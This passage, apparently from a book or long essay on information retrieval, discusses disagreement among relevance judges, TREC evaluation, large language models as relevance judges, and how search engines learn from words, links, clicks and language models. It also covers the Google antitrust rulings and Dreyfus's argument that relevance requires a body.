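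Other disagreements arise because judges imagine different people behind the query. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, re-judged part of a 2019 TREC collection of short passages and 43 Bing queries, which have no description or narrative. One query was about the types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, that cerebral palsy can cause. One judge imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect their brother or sister. The other judge rejected almost everything because they imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between the two conditions. Another query, "dog day afternoon meaning", could have been about the phrase or the film.

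With yes-or-no judgements, kappa between the new judges and the original ones was about 0.3. On TREC's four-point scale, it was between 0.11 and 0.19. The judges were academics who study search, so inexperience is unlikely to be the main explanation for the low agreement.

### What people weigh besides the topic

From the early 1990s, researchers also asked people with real needs why they kept some documents and discarded others. Linda Schamber interviewed 30 users of weather information and sorted their reasons into 22 categories. Carol Barry found 23 categories in interviews with 18 academics who had asked for a literature search. The two compared their lists and found ten criteria in common, despite the groups' different needs.

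Saracevic groups the criteria from 16 such studies under seven headings. Three concern the document: its content, its form and availability, and whether people can trust it. The other four concern how it fits the person's situation, understanding, feelings and beliefs. Topic is usually the most important criterion, but people combine it with others. People also weigh the criteria differently. Children, for example, care little about a source's authority, while university teachers care a lot. During a long project, people's choice of documents changes more than their criteria do.

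Most of these studies only list or count the reasons people give, but two tested how much the reasons mattered. In 2006, Yunjie Xu and Zhiwei Chen asked 132 students to search the web and rate two of the documents they found. Topic and novelty were most strongly associated with relevance, and reliability and ease of understanding less strongly. Xu then studied people searching out of personal interest. When they searched for fun, topic and ease of understanding mattered but novelty did not.

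These findings limit what one can infer from a good score at TREC. Novelty depends on what a person has already read, which a TREC topic's title, description and narrative don't record. A judge who follows the narrative will therefore accept an article that the person read yesterday. The score may be a fair measure of topical relevance, but it is a much less direct measure of whether the results helped anyone.

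### Taube's objection and the reply

Mortimer Taube, whose company was one of the two parties to the failed test of the 1950s, wrote a note in 1965 on what he called the pseudo-mathematics of relevance. He objected that if relevance is subjective, it cannot support this sort of mathematics. If one judge's decisions give a system a precision of 0.75, those of another equally qualified judge might give a different figure, so precision is not a property of the system in the way that temperature is a property of a room.

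Extending the example of judges A and B to three systems that each return 20 of the 100 documents shows how serious this is.

| | Both judges accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Neither accepts | Precision by A | Precision by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 15 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| System Y | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| System Z | 14 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

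Every precision score depends on the judge, as Taube would expect. System X still beats system Y with either judge, because it finds more of the documents that both accept. The ranking of X and Z changes with the judge, because X finds documents that only judge B accepts and Z finds ones that only judge A accepts. If most real comparisons are like the one between X and Y, researchers can use subjective judgements to find out which system is better, even if they can't say exactly how good it is.

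In 1968, Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton tested whether differences in relevance judgements change how search techniques rank. Their two sets of judgements overlapped by about 30 percent but ranked three techniques in the same order. Cleverdon had three experts rejudge documents for 42 of the Cranfield questions, and compared the resulting rankings of 19 indexing methods with the original ranking. The correlations were between 0.92 and 0.94.

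The best-known test is Ellen Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). Voorhees, who worked on TREC at NIST, had two additional people judge a sample of documents for each of just under 50 needs. NIST puts the total number of judges at 14. Each need then had three judges, and choosing one of them at random for each need can produce a vast number of complete and equally legitimate sets of judgements. Voorhees ranked 33 systems by many of these sets and compared the rankings.

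The average overlap among the judges was only 30 percent, but the rankings of the systems hardly changed. NIST reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings have a tau of 1. With 33 systems there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.938 means that about 16 pairs change order. Voorhees then repeated the study with 74 systems and judges from the University of Waterloo, and again found stable rankings despite an overlap of 33 percent.

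Saracevic found only seven experiments on this question, and in one of them the order of two search techniques did depend on the judges, though it used only seven queries and the differences in scores were small. He also counts as a conflicting result a 2001 study by Voorhees, which found that the systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones best at finding relevant pages in general. That seems to be a different point, since the standard changed and not the person applying it, but it does mean that the choice of standard can matter more than the choice of judge.

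On the 2019 collection, Parry and colleagues found a tau of 0.88 to 0.90 between the old and new rankings. The systems that moved most used language models or learned from their output, and some of these dropped several places. Researchers had developed systems against the same public judgements for years, so some systems may have become good at matching the original judges' reading of the queries. The new judges' own choices, treated as a search system's ranking, scored about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest that a score above 0.81 might be a sign of overfitting to one set of opinions.

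So the reply to Taube mostly succeeds for comparing systems. It doesn't justify the absolute figures, and it is weaker for systems trained on the disputed judgements.

### One person behind the average

Stable rankings are also little evidence of how well a system served any particular person. Suppose that system P scores 0.8 for 30 people and 0.3 for another 20, while system Q scores 0.5 for all 50. P has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, and might keep its lead even if the judges changed. But the 20 people for whom P scores 0.3 would have been better off with Q.

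Robert Burgin found something similar in 1992. He compared six ways of representing the documents on cystic fibrosis, using four sets of judgements. The choice of judges made no noticeable difference when results were averaged over 100 queries, but it often did for individual queries. Averaging protects a comparison from one judge's peculiarities, but it also hides the cases in which those peculiarities matched what someone actually needed.

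Wilfrid Lancaster's 1969 evaluation of MEDLARS, the US National Library of Medicine's search service, came closer to real use because it covered 299 requests from ordinary users, who judged the results themselves. Average precision was 50 percent and average recall 58 percent, but Lancaster warned against relying on these averages, because some searches did well on both measures while others missed most of the relevant articles. He also traced the causes of 797 missed articles. Poor communication between the user and the service contributed to a quarter of the misses, a failure that can't occur in a test that starts from a finished statement of need. Analyses like this take a long time, and in 2008 Saracevic wrote that nobody did them any more.

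Finally, a ranking can be stable even if every system in it is poor. If all of them ignored what users already knew, none would rank lower for it. NIST acknowledges such limits in a slide on criticisms of test collections, which includes the point that relevance "does not entail utility".

### Language models as judges

Judging documents is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use large language models for it. The model gets a query, a passage and a description of the grades, and returns a grade. As with comparisons between human judges, the rankings of systems match well, but individual judgements match much less well. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) reports that such methods regularly reach a tau above 0.9 with rankings based on human judgements, and a kappa of about 0.40 with the judgements themselves.

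Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025), in *TRUE*, had one model write rules about intent, accuracy, usefulness and similar matters from examples of each grade, and a second model apply them. On three TREC collections, kappa with human judges was only 0.20 to 0.25 on the four-point scale, and 0.35 to 0.46 when the grades were reduced to high and low. Rank correlations for whole systems were above 0.95 with the larger of two models and a common measure of ranking quality. They were lower for individual queries, and on the newest collection the correlation fell to about 0.34 for a measure based only on the position of the first relevant result, which is what matters to someone who stops reading once they find an answer.

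A model does better if it knows more about the need. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, had language models write descriptions and narratives for queries that had none, and then judge documents by them. For one of the models, these are the kappas with human judgements on the 2019 collection:

| What the judging model received | Kappa |
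|---|---|
| The query alone | 0.41 |
| A statement of need written from the query alone | 0.37 |
| A statement written from the query, one relevant passage and one irrelevant passage | 0.46 |

Elaborating on the query alone made the judgements slightly worse here, presumably because the model sometimes guessed wrong about what the person wanted. The improvement came with the two example passages, which reflect how the original judge had understood the query. Fuller statements also made four models agree more with one another and accept fewer passages. The models accepted 71 percent with only a title and 60 percent with a full statement, compared with 44 percent for the human judges.

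This leniency is one reason not to replace human judges with models. Keller and colleagues also cite evidence that adding a query's words to a document can mislead a model into labelling it relevant, and anyone who wants their page to rank highly has a motive to do this. Different models' judgements also match one another more than they match people's, so a panel of models does not provide independent judgements.

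Using language models to judge relevance can also be circular, because many search systems now use language models to rank results, and the judge may make the same mistakes as the systems it evaluates. A system that was better than its judge would lose points wherever it was right and the judge was wrong. Human judges can also penalize a system that is better than they are, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the systems being tested.

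Farzi holds that only humans can ultimately decide what is relevant. If relevance means what would help a person, this claim is too strong for most human judges, who are only estimating what would help someone else. The person searching has authority over her own ends, but a TREC judge who has never met her has no more authority over them than a model does. The better argument for keeping human judges is that an evaluation needs some evidence that doesn't come from the kind of system it is evaluating. This argument applies even if a model makes fewer mistakes than the average judge.

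### Judging for someone else

Premise 2 does not require a system to be infallible. A fairer standard is how well one person can judge relevance for another, which is only modestly well. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, quote Voorhees's estimate that 65 percent recall and 65 percent precision is a practical upper bound for search, because people agree with one another only to that extent. They add that systems which learn from a reviewer's judgements during a search can do considerably better, because these systems have evidence of how that reviewer judges, while a second person may have only the written request.

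Language models compare well with people on the 2019 collection too. On the four-point scale, their kappa with the original judges was 0.41 from the query alone, while the academics who re-judged it reached 0.19 at best. The comparison favours the models because the academics saw a sample with fewer plainly irrelevant passages, which tends to lower kappa. The models may also have seen the original judgements in training, since these have been public for years. Even so, it is hard to argue that a judge must have needs of its own to do about as well as a human stand-in at this task.

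Dreyfus could reply that the task already includes the help he thinks a machine requires. Someone with concerns has noticed a problem and put it into words, and in most TREC collections someone has also specified what would count as an answer. Results from an older TREC collection, whose needs have full descriptions and narratives written by people, give this reply some support. When Keller and colleagues gave a model those statements, its kappa with the human judges was 0.56. Kappa fell to 0.31 when the model worked from a statement that a model had written from the query alone. Adding three relevant and three irrelevant documents as clues to what the person had meant raised kappa only to 0.44.

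## How search engines learn what people find relevant

When Nora types *ibuprofen blood pressure tablets*, the search engine must estimate which documents will help her, because nobody at the company reads her query or judges documents for her. It bases the estimate on evidence that she supplies or that other people have left behind. Engineers have found several kinds of evidence since the 1960s, and each kind comes from different people.

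### Words and their weights

The simplest evidence of a page's relevance is the words its writer chose. Someone writing about ibuprofen will usually use the word, so a page that contains it is more likely to help Nora than one that doesn't. Rare words are better evidence than common ones. In 1972 Karen Spärck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposed giving each word the weight log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Suppose *ibuprofen* occurs in 1,000 of a million documents, *tablets* in 10,000, *pressure* in 50,000 and *blood* in 100,000. With logarithms to base 10, their weights are 3, 2, 1.3 and 1.

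A document that uses a word ten times is better evidence than one that uses it once, but not ten times better. BM25, a formula that Robertson and colleagues developed for TREC in the 1990s, therefore multiplies the weight of each word by

*f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*)

Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the document, and *k* is a constant, often 1.2. With *k* at 1.2, one occurrence gives a factor of 1, ten give 1.96, and the factor stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. This version is for documents of average length. The full formula gives longer documents less credit for the same count.

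If each word occurs once, a shop's page with all four of Nora's words scores 7.3. The guideline scores only 2.3 because it mentions blood pressure but refers to NSAIDs instead of ibuprofen and doesn't contain the word *tablets*. The formula uses no evidence about whether either page ever helped anyone, so it works just as well on a document that nobody has read yet.

### Asking the searcher

Nora could improve the results herself by marking some of them as relevant or irrelevant. This is called relevance feedback, and J. J. Rocchio devised the standard formula for it in the 1960s. It treats the query and each document as a list of word weights, and calculates a new query:

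new query = α × (old query) + β × (average of the relevant documents) − γ × (average of the irrelevant documents)

The constants determine how much each part counts. A common choice is α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15. Suppose Nora marks the trial report as relevant and the shop's page as irrelevant. Each word here has a weight of 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, to keep the sums short.

| Word | Old query | Trial report | Shop's page | New query |
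|---|---|---|---|---|
| ibuprofen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 |
| blood | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 |
| pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 |
| tablets | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| inhibitor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| NSAID | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| delivery | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula gives *delivery* a weight of −0.15, but systems usually replace negative weights with zero. The new query contains *inhibitor* and *NSAID*, which Nora didn't type and may not know. If a document's score is the sum of the weights of its words, the guideline's score rises from half that of the shop's page (2 against 4) to more than four-fifths (4.7 against 5.65). Nora hasn't seen the guideline, but its score rises because she approved of another document that uses the same terms.

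A searcher's own judgement of which results are relevant is the best evidence about her particular need, but few people will provide it. When the search engine Excite offered a "more like this" link next to its results, people used it in only about 4 percent of sessions, according to a 2000 study by Amanda Spink and colleagues. A system can avoid asking by assuming that its own top results are relevant and using them to revise the query. This often helps, but it adds no human judgement, so if the top results are mostly shops, the new query will find more shops.

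### Links

Links provide judgements from people who have never heard of Nora. Stoner's cluster engine was one proposal for using them. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published another in 1998 under the name PageRank. A page gets a high score if other pages with high scores link to it:

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/L(*q*)

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. L(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, *N* is the number of pages, and *d* is the damping factor, usually 0.85. The formula models a surfer who follows a random link 85 percent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

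Take three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With *d* = 0.85, (1 − *d*)/*N* is 0.05, so the equations are:

- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

Each score depends on the others, so the computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. If all three start at 1/3, the first round gives 0.333 for A, 0.192 for B and 0.475 for C. The second gives 0.454, 0.192 and 0.355. The scores settle at about 0.388, 0.215 and 0.397. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores much higher because C has a high score and links only to A, while B gets only half of what A passes on.

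PageRank doesn't depend on the query. A famous page about jaguars keeps its high score when someone searches for ibuprofen, so the engine has to combine the score with evidence of what the page is about. Link text can provide some of this evidence. If a charity's website links to a page on lisinopril with the words "blood pressure tablets", an engine can index that page under those words even if its author never used them.

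The people who made the links chose them for their own readers, and Nora may need something different. A page published this morning also has hardly any links. Links became less reliable once they affected rankings, because website owners then had a reason to create or buy them.

### From evidence to a ranking

The probability ranking principle is the classic rule for using this evidence to rank documents. Robertson published it in 1977 and credited the idea to William Cooper. According to the principle, a system serves its user best, given the data it has, if it estimates as accurately as it can how likely each document is to be relevant and ranks the most likely first.

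If the first *n* results have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ of being relevant, the expected number of relevant documents among them is *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ. This total is highest when those results are the *n* documents most likely to be relevant, so ranking documents by their probability of relevance maximizes it wherever the user stops reading.

The principle assumes that a document is either relevant or not, that the estimates are good, and that every document takes the same effort to read. It also assumes that a document's usefulness doesn't depend on which others the user has seen. The studies of novelty in the previous section contradict this last assumption, and the assumption can make a large difference.

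Suppose that 60 percent of people who type *jaguar* want the car and 40 percent want the animal, and that any page on the right subject will satisfy them. Each car page then has a 0.6 probability of being relevant, and each animal page 0.4. With room for two results, a search engine following the principle shows two car pages, because the expected number of relevant pages is 1.2, compared with 1.0 for one page of each kind. But two car pages satisfy only 60 percent of the people, while one page of each kind satisfies everyone. Robertson's paper already included a counterexample of this type, also from Cooper.

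The sum for the car pages is correct, but it is the wrong measure, because a second car page adds little for someone who wants the car and neither page helps someone who wants the animal. A better rule is to choose the second result by how likely it is to help someone the first result didn't help. If the first result is a car page, that probability is 0 for another car page and 1 for an animal page.

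To apply either rule, the engine needs a rough estimate of how many people want each kind of jaguar. The natural way to get one is to observe what searchers choose, since neither the word nor the pages contain that information.

### Clicks

Google learned from searchers' reactions on an enormous scale, as internal documents from the US antitrust case against it show. A set of slides by the engineer Eric Lehman has the heading "We do not understand documents. We fake it." In his notes for Google's search staff, Lehman explained that beyond some basics, "we hardly look at documents. We look at people." Google assumes a document is good if people react well to it, and probably bad if they react badly. Each searcher benefits from billions of past reactions and adds new ones for those who come later. Lehman therefore told his colleagues that they had to serve the user and also design interactions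 that Google could learn from.

In another presentation at Google, Lehman applied this to the page of results. He treated the traditional ten blue links as an implicit question to the user about which result is best, with the titles and previews as background and a click as the answer. He wrote that Google's bland design, which people had mocked, had made the results great.

Lehman acknowledged that his account was "grossly simplified" and that the method fails when a document is new, recently changed or rarely shown. The slides about faking it are undated, but in September 2023 he testified that they were from the end of 2016. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), he said he meant that computers couldn't read, so Google had people "read by proxy" and adopted their reactions as its own. He said he had used words like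 "magic" in the other talk to persuade the designers of the results page to keep it simple enough for their colleagues to interpret the clicks.

Lehman had left Google by the time he testified, and he was answering questions from the company's lawyer, who had reason to make user data sound less important. The slides are biased the other way, since he wrote them to convince people that such data mattered. But the two accounts agree on the main point, that in 2016 Google had minimal ability to assess documents directly.

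The simplest way to use clicks is to store them. Lehman described Navboost, a Google system that records whether people who entered a certain query clicked on a certain page, and adjusts the page's score accordingly. The adjustment can be large for common queries, but it is smaller for rare ones because Navboost has little data on them. For example, one person may have clicked on one result and two people on another, all of them in the United States, when the current user is in Australia. Perhaps nobody scrolled far enough to see a third result that was better than both.

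Recording more queries brings diminishing returns. Lehman said that the chance that a search engine has seen an incoming query before grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of queries already recorded. If going from one billion recorded queries to ten billion raised that chance from 50 to 60 percent, for example, reaching 70 percent would require another ninety billion.

A click is weak evidence of relevance. People choose from short previews before reading the page, and they tend to click on whatever is at the top. In a 2005 study, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped the first two results for some students, who still clicked more often on the one in first place. An engine can correct for this if it knows how often people look at each position. If only 20% of people look at the fifth result, each click there should count five times. This can't help a page that the engine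 never shows, because that page gets no clicks to count.

People may also click on things that don't help them. In his slides *Unified Click Prediction*, Lehman (2016) warned that showing people whatever they wanted to click on would promote clickbait and pornography and demote official pages. He compared this approach to cheating by memorizing the material instead of understanding it. Google's strategy was still to predict clicks, boost the results likely to get them, and then patch the problems. The slides call this the "Wrong thing to do", but predicting clicks was close to the real goal and Google was "really, really good at it."

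Clicks are even worse for testing such a system. One of Lehman's colleagues had written that Navboost alone did more to increase clicks than the rest of Google's ranking. Lehman testified that this was true but misleading. Navboost promotes pages that people clicked on before, and people tend to click on the same pages again. If people like a bad page, Navboost will promote it, the page will get more clicks, and Navboost will seem to have succeeded.

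### Learning how to combine the evidence

For each page, a search engine combines a word score, a link score, a click record and many other figures, each weighted by how much it should count. Engineers used to set these weights largely by hand. In learned ranking, a program adjusts them until the results agree with examples of good rankings.

RankNet, which Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2005, learns from pairs. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the current scores of two pages, the model's probability that the first should rank higher is

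P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

Suppose a human rater prefers the guideline to the shop's page, but the program scores the guideline 1 and the shop's page 2. The formula gives the rater's choice a probability of only 0.27. If the score is a weighted sum of features, training then raises the weights of features on which the guideline has the higher value and lowers the weights of those on which the shop's page does. After training on many such pairs, the program can rank pages no rater has seen, provided the same features indicate relevance on those pages.

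The examples can come from paid raters or from clicks. Ratings are better evidence of quality, but clicks are far more plentiful. Lehman compared about a million ratings with about 100 billion clicks, which are enough to reveal patterns that a sample of ratings would miss. For example, Google was ranking pages with *dvm* (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title too low for queries beginning with *dr*. One set of ratings contained a couple of examples of this pattern, while the click data contained about a million.

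A program that has learned this association can apply it to a vet whose name nobody has ever searched for. Lehman drew the same distinction in court between memorization systems, such as Navboost, and generalization systems, which fill gaps in the data. If people behaved one way in 300 similar cases, a generalization system predicts that they will do the same in the 301st. He said that most of Google's work on clicks over the previous 10 to 15 years had gone into generalization systems. So even before large language models, Google's ranking used patterns learned from past clicks as well as the recorded clicks themselves.

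### Language models

Lehman had expected machines to need such data to learn language at all. He reasoned that language has meaning because it means something to people, so a machine would have to learn it from how people interact with text. He was shocked to find that very large models could learn it from text alone.

Around 2018, Google developed BERT, a language model that learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Engineers then trained it further on queries paired with relevant and irrelevant passages. Google first applied it to the short answers that sometimes appear above the search results. According to Lehman, BERT beat all of the company's existing systems for that task combined, by a large margin. On December 26, 2018, he wrote to colleagues that learning from raw text could largely replace huge amounts of user feedback. This email deserves more weight than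 his similar statements in court because he wrote it almost two years before the government sued.

BERT's further training still relied on human judgments, using pairs of queries and passages that paid raters had marked as good, bad or in between. Its successor MUM, which was nearly ready for use in 2021, needed fewer of these ratings. MUM did about a thousand times as much computation as BERT for each unit of text, was trained without click or query data, and could often learn a new task from two or three examples.

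Language models now do two main jobs in ranking. In the first, a model turns each document into a list of numbers called a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The engine does this in advance, and when a query arrives, it finds the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Nora's "blood pressure tablets" may then match a guideline on ACE inhibitors, although the two phrases share no words. In the second, a model processes the query and a document together and estimates how well they match. This is more accurate but much slower, so engines usually reserve it for the best candidates from a faster search.

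Since 2023, general-purpose language models have also been able to rank documents without special training. Weiwei Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 to order lists of passages by relevance to a query, and it matched or outperformed rankers trained on many human judgements. As of 2026, language models also write practice queries and relevance labels for training smaller, cheaper rankers.

Older methods such as word matching remain useful alongside newer systems. In court, Judge Amit Mehta asked Lehman how a search engine would handle the news that Taylor Swift was dating a football player, when years of clicks had connected her with other things. Lehman replied that word matching responds fastest, because it finds new pages as soon as they contain the right words. When COVID appeared, many of Google's newer systems didn't recognize the word or its synonyms, but word matching worked.

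Lehman predicted that within five to ten years search engines would rely mainly on language models, and that user data would matter much less. He thought search engines would still need that data to determine what is popular. A model can identify hundreds of pages as relevant to *toothpaste*, but its output may not reflect which brands people currently prefer.

### User data in court

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) describes user data as a critical input at every stage of search. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals together, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Of 3.7 million different query phrases analyzed, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. Mehta also found that generative AI had not yet reduced the need for user data by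 much.

In a later passage, which Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes, Mehta listed uses other than ranking. They include deciding which websites to crawl and how often, making sure the index covers a wide range of subjects, and keeping results up to date.

The advantage is greatest for rare queries. According to the plaintiffs' filing, *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, their expert found that 99.8 percent of the phrases entered on Google between one and four times had never appeared on Bing. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since any smaller engine will miss most phrases that hardly anyone uses. But it fits with what Lehman said about diminishing returns. Google would learn almost nothing from another million clicks on *weather*. But if Google has received a query twenty times, an engine with a twentieth of the traffic will have received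 it about once, which isn't enough to reveal a pattern.

In his *Memorandum Opinion* of September 2, 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share some of its index and user-interaction data, but not its advertising data, with qualified competitors. The order lasts six years and covers data behind RankEmbed, a ranking system based on a language model. Google trained RankEmbed on search logs and raters' scores, but needed only a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models. RankEmbed produced better results, especially for rare queries.

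The final judgment followed in December 2025. Another *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that competitors must show every year that they still plan to compete, so that nobody obtains the data under false pretences. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, had warned that Mehta had cut the plaintiffs' data-sharing plan so much that it might have little effect.

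Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the sharing, arguing that it could not recover its trade secrets even if it later won the appeal, as Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reports. Mehta refused on May 7. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that he accepted the plaintiffs' argument that the sharing was still months away, so Google could not yet show that sharing would cause irreparable harm. Google may ask again. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* adds that the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the choice of competitors were far from settled. According to Mehta's *Order* (2026) of May 29, a technical committee advises on these matters and on how often Google must release the data.

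The appeal is still pending. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding of monopoly, while the government wants stricter remedies. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9.

The European Union issued a similar order in July 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals* (2026) reports. The dispute there centered on rare queries. Google tried and failed to remove more than 90 percent of distinct queries from the shared data, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). Rare queries are the ones rivals most lack, but also the most likely to identify someone, for example by combining a surname with an illness. Google has since challenged the order in an EU court on privacy grounds and asked for its suspension, according to The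 News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

### How much is borrowed

When thousands of people have already typed a query, a search engine can do well mainly by showing the results that satisfied them. In these cases, its competence is closest to a record of other people's judgements. But Google has reported for years that it has never seen about 15 percent of each day's searches before. For those, an engine has to generalize or fall back on matching words.

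A search system can learn a good deal about topical relevance from text alone. In 2021 Gautier Izacard and colleagues trained a language model called Contriever to give similar vectors to passages cut from the same document, using no queries, clicks or ratings. They then compared it with BM25 on 15 collections. On 11 of them, Contriever placed more of the relevant documents among its first hundred results.

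In 2021, Nandan Thakur and colleagues tested ten search systems on 18 collections. Models that compared vectors and had learned from Bing users' queries still often did worse than BM25 on other kinds of material, such as scientific or financial texts. The most reliable systems processed the query and the document together, which takes much more computation.

A harder test is BRIGHT, a collection from 2024 in which the relevant document often shares neither words nor an obvious subject with the query. For a mathematics problem, it might be the solution to a different problem that uses the same theorem. A leading model that scored 59 out of 100 on a standard set of collections scored 18 on BRIGHT. By the summer of 2025, systems that reasoned about the query and the candidate documents had passed 40. No users had linked these queries to these documents by clicking, so the improvement is hard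 to explain as better use of click records.

Text is also a record of human judgements, because writers put together things that belong together. This extends Stoner's point about links. But if a system can select the right document for a question nobody has asked before, the selection is its own, even though it learned how to make it from other people. A medical student also learns from books what is relevant to a patient, and we don't conclude that the student is only repeating the judgements in them.

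The record of what people do when they search remains hard to replace where relevance depends on facts about the searchers. General knowledge can't reveal what share of people typing *jaguar* this week want the car. If a film about jaguars comes out on Friday, that share may change by Saturday, and the engine will have to learn the change from what people do.

Dreyfus and Stoner were arguing about a Google that worked mainly with words and links, and the 2016 slides still describe an engine that relied mostly on people's judgments of relevance. Engines in 2026 rely on those judgments less, and can recognize what a document is about and what question it could answer well beyond the cases people have judged. They are much less able to tell what a particular person wants. A language model can work out that the guideline applies to people who take lisinopril, but Nora's query doesn't mention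 lisinopril, and clicks from other people who typed the same four words won't reveal which tablets she takes.

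## Does finding what is relevant require a body and concerns?

In 2001 Hubert Dreyfus applied his view of relevance to the web and predicted that search engines would serve people badly. In 2009 he withdrew the prediction because of Google. Either his argument contained a mistake or Google only appeared to succeed, a possibility he had raised in 2001.

### The argument of 2001

Dreyfus's book *On the Internet* asks what people would lose if they lived mainly online. By the body he means more than flesh. He includes the moods that make things matter to us, and our exposure to failure, injury and death, so concerns come with having a body. The second edition, *On the Internet* (Dreyfus, 2009), reprints most of his argument about search in a lightly edited form. It has three premises and a conclusion:

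- What is relevant to people depends on interests, and on an understanding of the world, that they have because they have bodies.
- Nobody can write all of that understanding down as facts for a computer to use.
- A search engine responds only to the form of what it stores, such as which words a page contains and which pages link to it. It has no access to what they mean.
- Therefore, a search engine can't reliably find what is relevant to people.

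In support of the first premise, Dreyfus points out that our world suits creatures who get tired, keep their balance and move forwards more easily than backwards. He thinks we would notice this only if we visited a world built by creatures with, say, spherical or gaseous bodies.

His evidence for the second premise is Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began in 1985. Lenat wanted the facts that encyclopedia writers take for granted, for example that when George Washington was in the Capitol, his left foot was there too. Dreyfus judged the project a failure after it had run for fifteen years and cost at least fifteen million dollars. One demonstration was a program that searched a set of only twenty pictures. A Stanford professor reported that the request "Someone relaxing" produced one picture, of three men in beachwear holding surfboards. Cyc had connected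 relaxing with attributes already entered for that picture. Even with twenty pictures, he added, the system didn't work very well.

A person can tell that push-ups aren't relaxing by imagining doing one, but Cyc could deduce it only after a programmer had labelled a picture of push-ups as showing someone making an effort. Dreyfus wrote that Cyc could contain many facts about chewing and whistling and still be unable to work out whether people can whistle while chewing gum.

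The example is good evidence that programmers can't list such facts fast enough. It is weaker evidence that a computer needs a body, because there may be other ways to get the same answers. Current AI models learn from text and captioned pictures, and they can usually tell a picture of push-ups from one of somebody relaxing without anyone having listed facts about bodies for them.

For the third premise, Dreyfus compares the web with a library. A librarian classifies a book by what it means and what readers are likely to want. On the web, anyone can link any page to any other for any reason, so someone reading about tortoises may end up at Zeno's paradox. A program treats all links alike. Dreyfus repeats an estimate that search engines of this kind could find at most 2 percent of the relevant sites.

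He ends by citing Don Swanson, a former dean of the library school at the University of Chicago. In *Historical note*, Swanson (1988) held that fully automatic retrieval could not be consistently effective. He argued that to judge relevance, we must know who we are, what kind of world we live in and "why we want what we seek". He could hardly imagine a mechanism acquiring this self-knowledge, being given it, or doing the job without it.

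Swanson knew from his own experiments what machines could do. CLIR's *Automatic Indexing* (2020) describes a $68,216 grant he received in 1959 to find out whether machines could recognize the meanings of words and assign subject headings accordingly. His results, published in 1960, favoured searching text by computer over subject indexing by people.

Cyc was an attempt at the second of Dreyfus's three possibilities, giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. Dreyfus has arguments against the first two, but he rules out the third only by assuming that the form of the web is not a good guide to what people find relevant. If it were a good guide, a search engine that responds only to form could succeed, just as a thermometer that responds only to heat helps a doctor find out who is ill.

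### Links as judgements

Stoner challenged this assumption in 2004, arguing that a program can use the human judgements in links, which he called "machine-readable relevance judgements". He objected that Dreyfus had written as if every page were linked to every other, when in fact people link selectively. Someone with a site about Plato's *Republic* will link to other sites about Plato more often than to one about *Star Trek*.

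The engine he proposed would group pages by their links, so it could also return a page because of the other pages in its group. One of his examples is a page about the grammar of Klingon, an alien language in *Star Trek*. Its author treats Klingon as a real language and never mentions the show. The page matches the query "Star Trek alien language resources" poorly because it contains neither *Star* nor *Trek*. But fans link to it, so the engine would group it with pages where those words are common.

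Google counted links as votes instead. In Stoner's terms, it used people's judgements of quality, while he wanted to use their judgements of relevance. A thousand votes for the Klingon page would raise its score without connecting it to *Star Trek*. However, Google also used link text, so a link with the words "Star Trek language guide" would have made the connection.

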